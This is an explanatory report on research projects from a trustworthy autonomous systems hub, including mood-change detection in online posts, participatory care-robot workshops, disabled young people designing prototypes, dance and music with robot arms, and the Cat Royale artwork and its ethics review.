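For *Detecting Moments of Change and Suicidal Risks in Longitudinal User Texts*, Azim, Singh and Middleton (2022) trained a single model to predict both changes in mood and the risk of suicide. They built it for a shared task, in which several research teams work on the same problem. In *ConversationMoC*, a 2024 workshop paper, Singh, Middleton and colleagues examined whether other people's replies help to reveal a change in mood. They acknowledge the hub's grant and two others.

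The labelled posts for this second study came from Reddit instead of Kooth. Three annotators read 967 conversations from 15 mental health forums and labelled the mood of the person who had started each one. Apart from neutral, there were four moods, which differ in whether they are positive or negative and active or passive:

| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Anger | Joy |
| Passive | Sadness | Optimism |

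A move across or down the table counts as an "escalation", and a diagonal move, such as from sadness to joy, counts as a "switch". The annotators agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.808, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the labels do not show whether someone is getting better or worse, because a move from anger to joy and a move from joy to anger are both escalations. A moderator would need to know which had happened when deciding whom to help first.

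The classifier turns each post into a list of numbers and links the posts in three networks. One links replies, another links posts with similar emotions, and the third links posts with similar sentiment. It then updates each post's numbers using those of the posts linked to it:

`H_new = max over i of ReLU(D_i^(-1/2) A_i D_i^(-1/2) H_old W)`

Here H contains the numbers for all the posts, A_i records the links in network i, and D_i adjusts for how many links each post has. W contains the weights the classifier learns in training, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The classifier calculates a result for each network and keeps the largest values. Singh and colleagues found that this improved performance, especially when they combined all three networks.

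Accuracy alone would be a misleading measure of success here. Of the 9,221 labelled posts, 7,282 showed no change in mood:

7,282 ÷ 9,221 ≈ 79%

A program that always answered "no change" would therefore be right 79% of the time but miss everyone whose mood had shifted. Moderators need to know how many real changes the classifier finds and how many false alarms it raises. Those figures would have to be measured on Kooth, because its young users may use different slang and hint at distress in different ways from people on Reddit.

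### Consent, vehicles and the environment

Consent Verification in Autonomous Systems dealt with the privacy of personal data. Inah Omoronyia, a software engineer at Glasgow, presented it at the 2021 conference. Naiseh and colleagues describe its aim as automating some of the work of a data protection officer. Software would decide whether data is personal, when to ask for consent and whether a use is in the person's best interests. It would also check for unplanned sharing and for changes in how a system uses the data. Deciding whether data is personal can be difficult. One temperature reading from a heating system reveals little, but a year of readings could show when a family is usually away. Deciding what is in someone's best interests is harder still, because it requires a judgement about that person's values as well as the rules on data.

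Two exhibits at the 2024 showcase concerned vehicles. One was a dialogue interface for creating simulated driving scenarios in which developers could test an autonomous vehicle's behaviour. The other, Mind the Gap, aimed to ensure that the people accountable for an autonomous system have enough knowledge of it and control over it. This responds to the concern at the Trust Me? workshop that human supervisors might take the blame for a machine's mistakes. Either exhibit may have come from a node rather than a Hub project.

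The showcase's session on energy and the environment featured three projects besides the Evtonomy route planner for electric cars. Calum Imrie of York presented ASPEN, which aimed to detect forest pests and diseases earlier. Michael Stead of Lancaster presented InterNET ZERO, which was about making autonomous systems use resources more responsibly, and Gisela Reyes-Cruz of Nottingham presented the Citizen Carbon Budget. The programme gives no methods or results for these projects. Resource use also matters for ASPEN, because building and running forest-monitoring equipment takes materials and energy, which reduces the environmental benefit of finding a disease early.

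## What did artists, disabled people and the public contribute?

The hub also supported projects in which artists, dancers, musicians, school students and members of the public built, played or performed with robots. In surveys and laboratory tests, researchers usually choose the robot and the questions in advance, so someone who rates a photograph of a care robot has little chance to describe a different machine or object to the idea altogether. De Saille, Greenwood and colleagues argue in *Using LEGO® SERIOUS® Play with stakeholders for RRI* (2022) that users tend to see care robots too late to change the design. They think this helps explain why researchers had tried out many such robots over the previous decade but few had become widely used. Cost is probably another reason, since the same paper describes adaptable robots as too expensive for most people and for public budgets.

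*TAS for Cats* (Schneiders, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2023) gives three further reasons to work with artists: they often find new uses for technology, exhibitions let the public meet it fairly safely, and the creative industries matter to the economy and society. In the method it describes, artists lead the work while researchers help to build it and study what happens. The research questions may emerge only along the way, which *Cat Royale* (Adams, Tandavanitj and colleagues, 2025) contrasts with hypothesis-led science. This approach can reveal problems nobody had thought to ask about, but not how common they are or what causes them, because the groups are small, there is usually no comparison group, and the people who report the results often helped to make the work.

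### Imagined robot carers and open laboratories

In the LEGO workshops, De Saille and colleagues asked people to imagine a care robot before anyone had designed one. They posted kits of 56 bricks to 85 people and met them on Zoom in 15 groups. Forty were members of the public and 11 used care services. The other 34 provided, commissioned or studied care, or worked on robots.

Each participant built a model of a robot caring for someone and told its story. They then changed the model to tell the opposite story, for example by showing what would make a contented person uncomfortable. Finally, they modelled the qualities they would insist on if the robot were caring for them, and each group ranked the qualities.

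Many participants wanted a robot to do housework, but they disagreed about whether it should help with washing, dressing and using the toilet. Some valued human touch, while others thought a machine would be more dignified. Professional carers and social workers were very positive about the robots they imagined, which surprised the researchers. One social worker described a robot that could help people out of bed when they wanted to get up, rather than when a care worker was free.

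De Saille and colleagues say they cannot generalise from these early results. The participants also tended to imagine highly intelligent robots that could hold a conversation, so their enthusiasm may not extend to the machines councils could buy. A later project, which de Saille describes in *Not losing our jobs anytime soon*, brought the method closer to a real design. Council workers and the technicians developing a dressing robot used LEGO to map the care system together.

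OPEN-TAS tried to involve the public through what Heriot-Watt University's *Introducing OPEN-TAS* (2021) calls an "open laboratories programme". *Robot telepresence as a practical tool for responsible and open research*, by Waterstone, Robillard and Prescott, probably describes the same work. It argues for telepresence, in which a visitor controls a robot from a distance and sees and hears through it. Visitors could watch research in progress without travelling to the laboratory. But because they would steer the robot themselves, they would learn little about relying on one that makes its own decisions.

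### Disabled young people as designers

Nine students aged 12 to 18 at a special school in South Yorkshire were co-researchers in Reimagining Trustworthy Autonomous Systems with Disabled Young People. They had a range of physical and cognitive impairments. The computer scientist Colin Paterson says in the University of York's *Trustworthy autonomous systems for all?* (2023) that the reason for the project was that the design of autonomous systems is neither equitable nor participatory.

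The group first discussed what trust is, how people make or break it, and whether they themselves trusted technology. They came to see trust as a relationship between people, and the University of Sheffield's *On building trust* describes it as something people achieve together. The students' trust in a machine therefore depended partly on the people behind it, and *Project reflections*, a page by the team, mentions the academics and the designers, whom the students met. The team also asked whether other people trusted disabled young people to lead and design. These accounts are the academics' summaries, so it is hard to tell how much of this the students would have put the same way.

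In three further workshops, the students learned to work with cardboard and simple electronics, and then made four prototypes:

- A message sender for people who are deaf or do not speak. It moved a pointer to "Art" or "Maths" in response to a sound, such as a clap, or a button.
- A tea tray on a small robot, which a student who used a wheelchair could control from a touch screen. The cups fell over when it stopped, so the team added a stabilising leg.
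- Chompy, which began as a talking therapy robot and became a set of chattering teeth with wobbly eyes.
- An electric fan for the badly ventilated workshop room.

White, Buxton and colleagues (2025), in *Disabled Young People as Researchers, Designers and Makers*, argue that designers should start by assuming that disabled young people have the capacity to do research and make technology. They draw on critical disability studies, a field that treats disability as a reason to rethink society instead of a fault in a person that needs a cure. In their view, everyone's capacity depends on help from others. For example, when one student had to leave for care or medication, the team stopped work until the student returned. The students' ideas went beyond medical aids to include a boxing opponent and a dance teacher.

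The workshops are good evidence that designers who think only of medical aids will miss much of what disabled teenagers want. They are weaker evidence of the teenagers' capacity to design, because the project assumed it from the start, teachers chose the students, and adults helped with the technical work. White and colleagues could rightly reply that all designers need help, but then no result of the workshops could have counted against their claim. They admit that the students did not attend the main meetings where the team analysed the results, which is an awkward gap in a paper arguing that disabled young people should be involved in all research. None of the four prototypes made significant decisions for itself, so the students did not have to rely on an autonomous system of their own design.

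### Dancers and musicians

Embodied Trust studied trust through touch and movement. Its partners included Candoco, a dance company of disabled and non-disabled performers. *Somatic Safety* (2025) reports five three-day workshops over 15 months. The dancers used contact improvisation, a form of dance in which partners respond to each other's touch, weight and movement. After trying several kinds of robot, they chose robot arms for the quality of their movement.

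In the third and fourth workshops, the dancers used two connected robot arms that copied each other. One dancer moved an arm while another responded to its twin, and they could also record a movement and replay it. The team expected the dancers' experience of physical risk to teach them about aspects of safety that are hard to put into words. Engineers can limit an arm's speed and force, but someone who dances with it also learns how it pushes back and when to move away. On this account, safety is partly a skill people learn through physical experience, and their trust grows as they learn it.

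This is a useful addition to the usual engineering view, but it may not apply to care. The dancers were experts in moving with a partner, and they had up to 15 days to practise. A frail patient being lifted out of bed by a robot would have neither advantage. And when one dancer controlled the arms, the other was trusting a person as much as a machine.

In Jess+, a robot arm joined disabled and non-disabled musicians as they improvised. *Jess+* (2024) calls the system a "digital score" because the arm's gestures replace printed music and prompt the musicians to play. A microphone picks up the ensemble's sound, and sensors record the disabled musician's brain activity and skin conductance, which varies with sweating. The AI uses the sound and sensor data to choose the arm's next movement.

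The musicians felt that the robot was working with them, and *Jess+* reports that it changed how they played together. The robot's response to their brain and skin signals may not explain this, because improvising musicians are good at finding meaning in almost any gesture. A simple test would be to replay the arm's movements from an earlier session without telling the musicians. If they still felt that the robot was working with them, its presence would matter more than its response to their signals.

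### How Cat Royale worked

Cat Royale was the hub's flagship artwork. The artists' group Blast Theory built a colourful room with dens, high perches and walkways, and put a robot arm in the middle. Three cats, Ghostbuster and his offspring Clover and Pumpkin, spent six hours a day there for 12 days in 2023. In that time, the arm offered them more than 500 games and treats.

A program called the decision engine suggested each activity. At first it chose at random, and later it favoured what each cat had seemed to enjoy. The artists accepted or rejected each suggestion and, after the game, scored how keenly each cat had played, from 0 to 5. The program used these scores to estimate the cats' happiness.

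People controlled much more than the film of the cats suggests. *Designing Multispecies Worlds for Robots, Cats, and Humans* (Schneiders, Mancini and colleagues, 2024) reports that the artists rejected 226 suggestions. If they allowed about 500, they rejected roughly three in ten. Some of the rejected suggestions would have repeated a recent game, strained the robot arm or given a cat too many treats. The arm was slow, could lift only half a kilogram and could move only while an operator held down a switch. A welfare officer scored each cat's stress every 15 minutes, and staff from the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, also supervised.

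The operator often had to improvise. On the third day, a feather boa caught on a pipe. The operator released the switch and freed the boa by moving the arm one joint at a time. On the tenth day, Clover discovered she could overpower the arm by pulling from a certain angle. One joint dropped, and for a moment the operator could not control the arm. Clover eventually dragged away an orange toy bird, whose string tipped over the water fountain. *Tangles* (2025) describes the arm bending under her force until the operators decided to let go of the toy.

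No cat had to leave because of stress or injury. The perches let the cats watch before they approached, and the soft toys drew their attention away from the arm. Schneiders and colleagues conclude that designers must plan a robot's surroundings as carefully as the robot itself. They also want people to keep a role in looking after pets, even where software could take over, because owners may enjoy the work and it strengthens their bond with the animal.

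The events in the room support the first conclusion well, but they do not show that the decision engine improved the games. The artists who scored the cats' play also wanted the artwork to succeed, and their rejections affected what the program could learn. The team did not compare the engine's choices with random ones, or the arm with a person waving the same toys.

The main aim was to make the public think about trusting robots with those they love. Blast Theory's *Cat Royale* gives an audience of more than 400,000 for the time-delayed video in Brisbane. The video played in a city-centre mall, so that figure may include many people who only glanced at it. Kate Devlin of King's College London prepared a survey for visitors to the London exhibition. In July 2025, more than two years after the cats went home, Adams and colleagues were still analysing how audiences had responded.

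Any results will need careful interpretation because the robot was meant to look as if it played with the cats by itself. Blast Theory explains the switch and the welfare officer on its website, but a gallery visitor who saw only part of the film might not know about them. That visitor could decide to trust the robot even though the cats' safety depended largely on the people behind the one-way glass.

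### Ethical objections to Cat Royale

Three committees at the University of Nottingham reviewed the project over 18 months. *Charting Ethical Tensions in Multispecies Technology Research through Beneficiary-Epistemology Space* (Benford, Schneiders and colleagues, 2024) describes the committees' objections and the makers' replies. The makers wrote this account themselves, although they showed drafts to committee members.

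The university's animal welfare committee found no clear experimental design and could not tell whether the project was for the cats or for people. The makers replied that it was an artwork and design project intended to benefit both, not an experiment on cat behaviour. The committee let them continue but still worried about the university's reputation. The computer science committee warned that the public might see AI "being forced onto animals without their consent" and fear that humans would be next. The makers replied that they had called the room a "cat utopia" to provoke questions about AI, and that their commitment to the cats' welfare was not in doubt.

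The hardest question was whether the cats could leave. The owner had given consent for them, and they could avoid the arm by staying on a perch or in a den. But the door stayed shut during each three-hour session, even if a cat was bored. The makers said the area outside was unsafe because it had cables, computers and a door that might be open to the street. The welfare officer or the owner could have a cat taken out at any time.

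This reply is only partly convincing, because a second safe room might have solved the problem and the makers also wanted to keep the artwork running. Benford and colleagues accept that the conflict between the cats' freedom and the needs of the work remained partly unresolved.

The veterinary school's committee also insisted that the makers present Cat Royale as a one-off whose results do not apply to other cats. Blast Theory nevertheless says on its website that it hopes to improve people's understanding of cats. Clara Mancini, an expert in animal-computer interaction who worked on the project, suggests there that it could produce hypotheses for more systematic research, which is a more realistic aim for a study of three cats from one family.

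The artists chose cats partly because they thought the animals' mixture of cuteness and independence would make audiences uneasy. The committees did not hear this reason, as the ethics application gave only practical ones, such as the cats' size. Benford and colleagues acknowledge the omission and suggest that a reviewer from the arts might have brought the reason out. It was relevant because the committees were weighing the risk to the cats against the value of the work.

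### Which budgets paid for the work

White and colleagues confirm in their acknowledgements that the project with disabled young people was a pump-priming project. The LEGO workshops probably were too. De Saille and colleagues describe them as "pump-priming" research and submitted their paper in January 2022, before projects from the second call could begin, which would put the workshops in the first round.

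The LEGO paper's funding statement names the hub and its grant, EP/V00784X/1, but White Rose Research Online lists the paper under EP/V026747/1, which belongs to one of the programme's nodes. The repository's record for the earlier pilot, *LEGO® Serious Play® in HRI research* (de Saille, Cameron and Sharkey, 2022), also gives the hub's number, so the node's number is probably a cataloguing mistake.

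Cat Royale was outside the three streams. Benford and colleagues say it was part of the hub's Creative Programme, which supported artists in making new work for the public. Science Gallery London's *Cat Royale* names the gallery and Queensland Museum as co-commissioners, and Blast Theory also receives public money from Arts Council England.

It remains uncertain which funding streams supported Embodied Trust, Jess+ and OPEN-TAS. Embodied Trust's workshops alone took 15 months, but projects in the second pump-priming round had to finish in 12 months, so a grant from that round could not have covered all the workshops without an extension or other funding.
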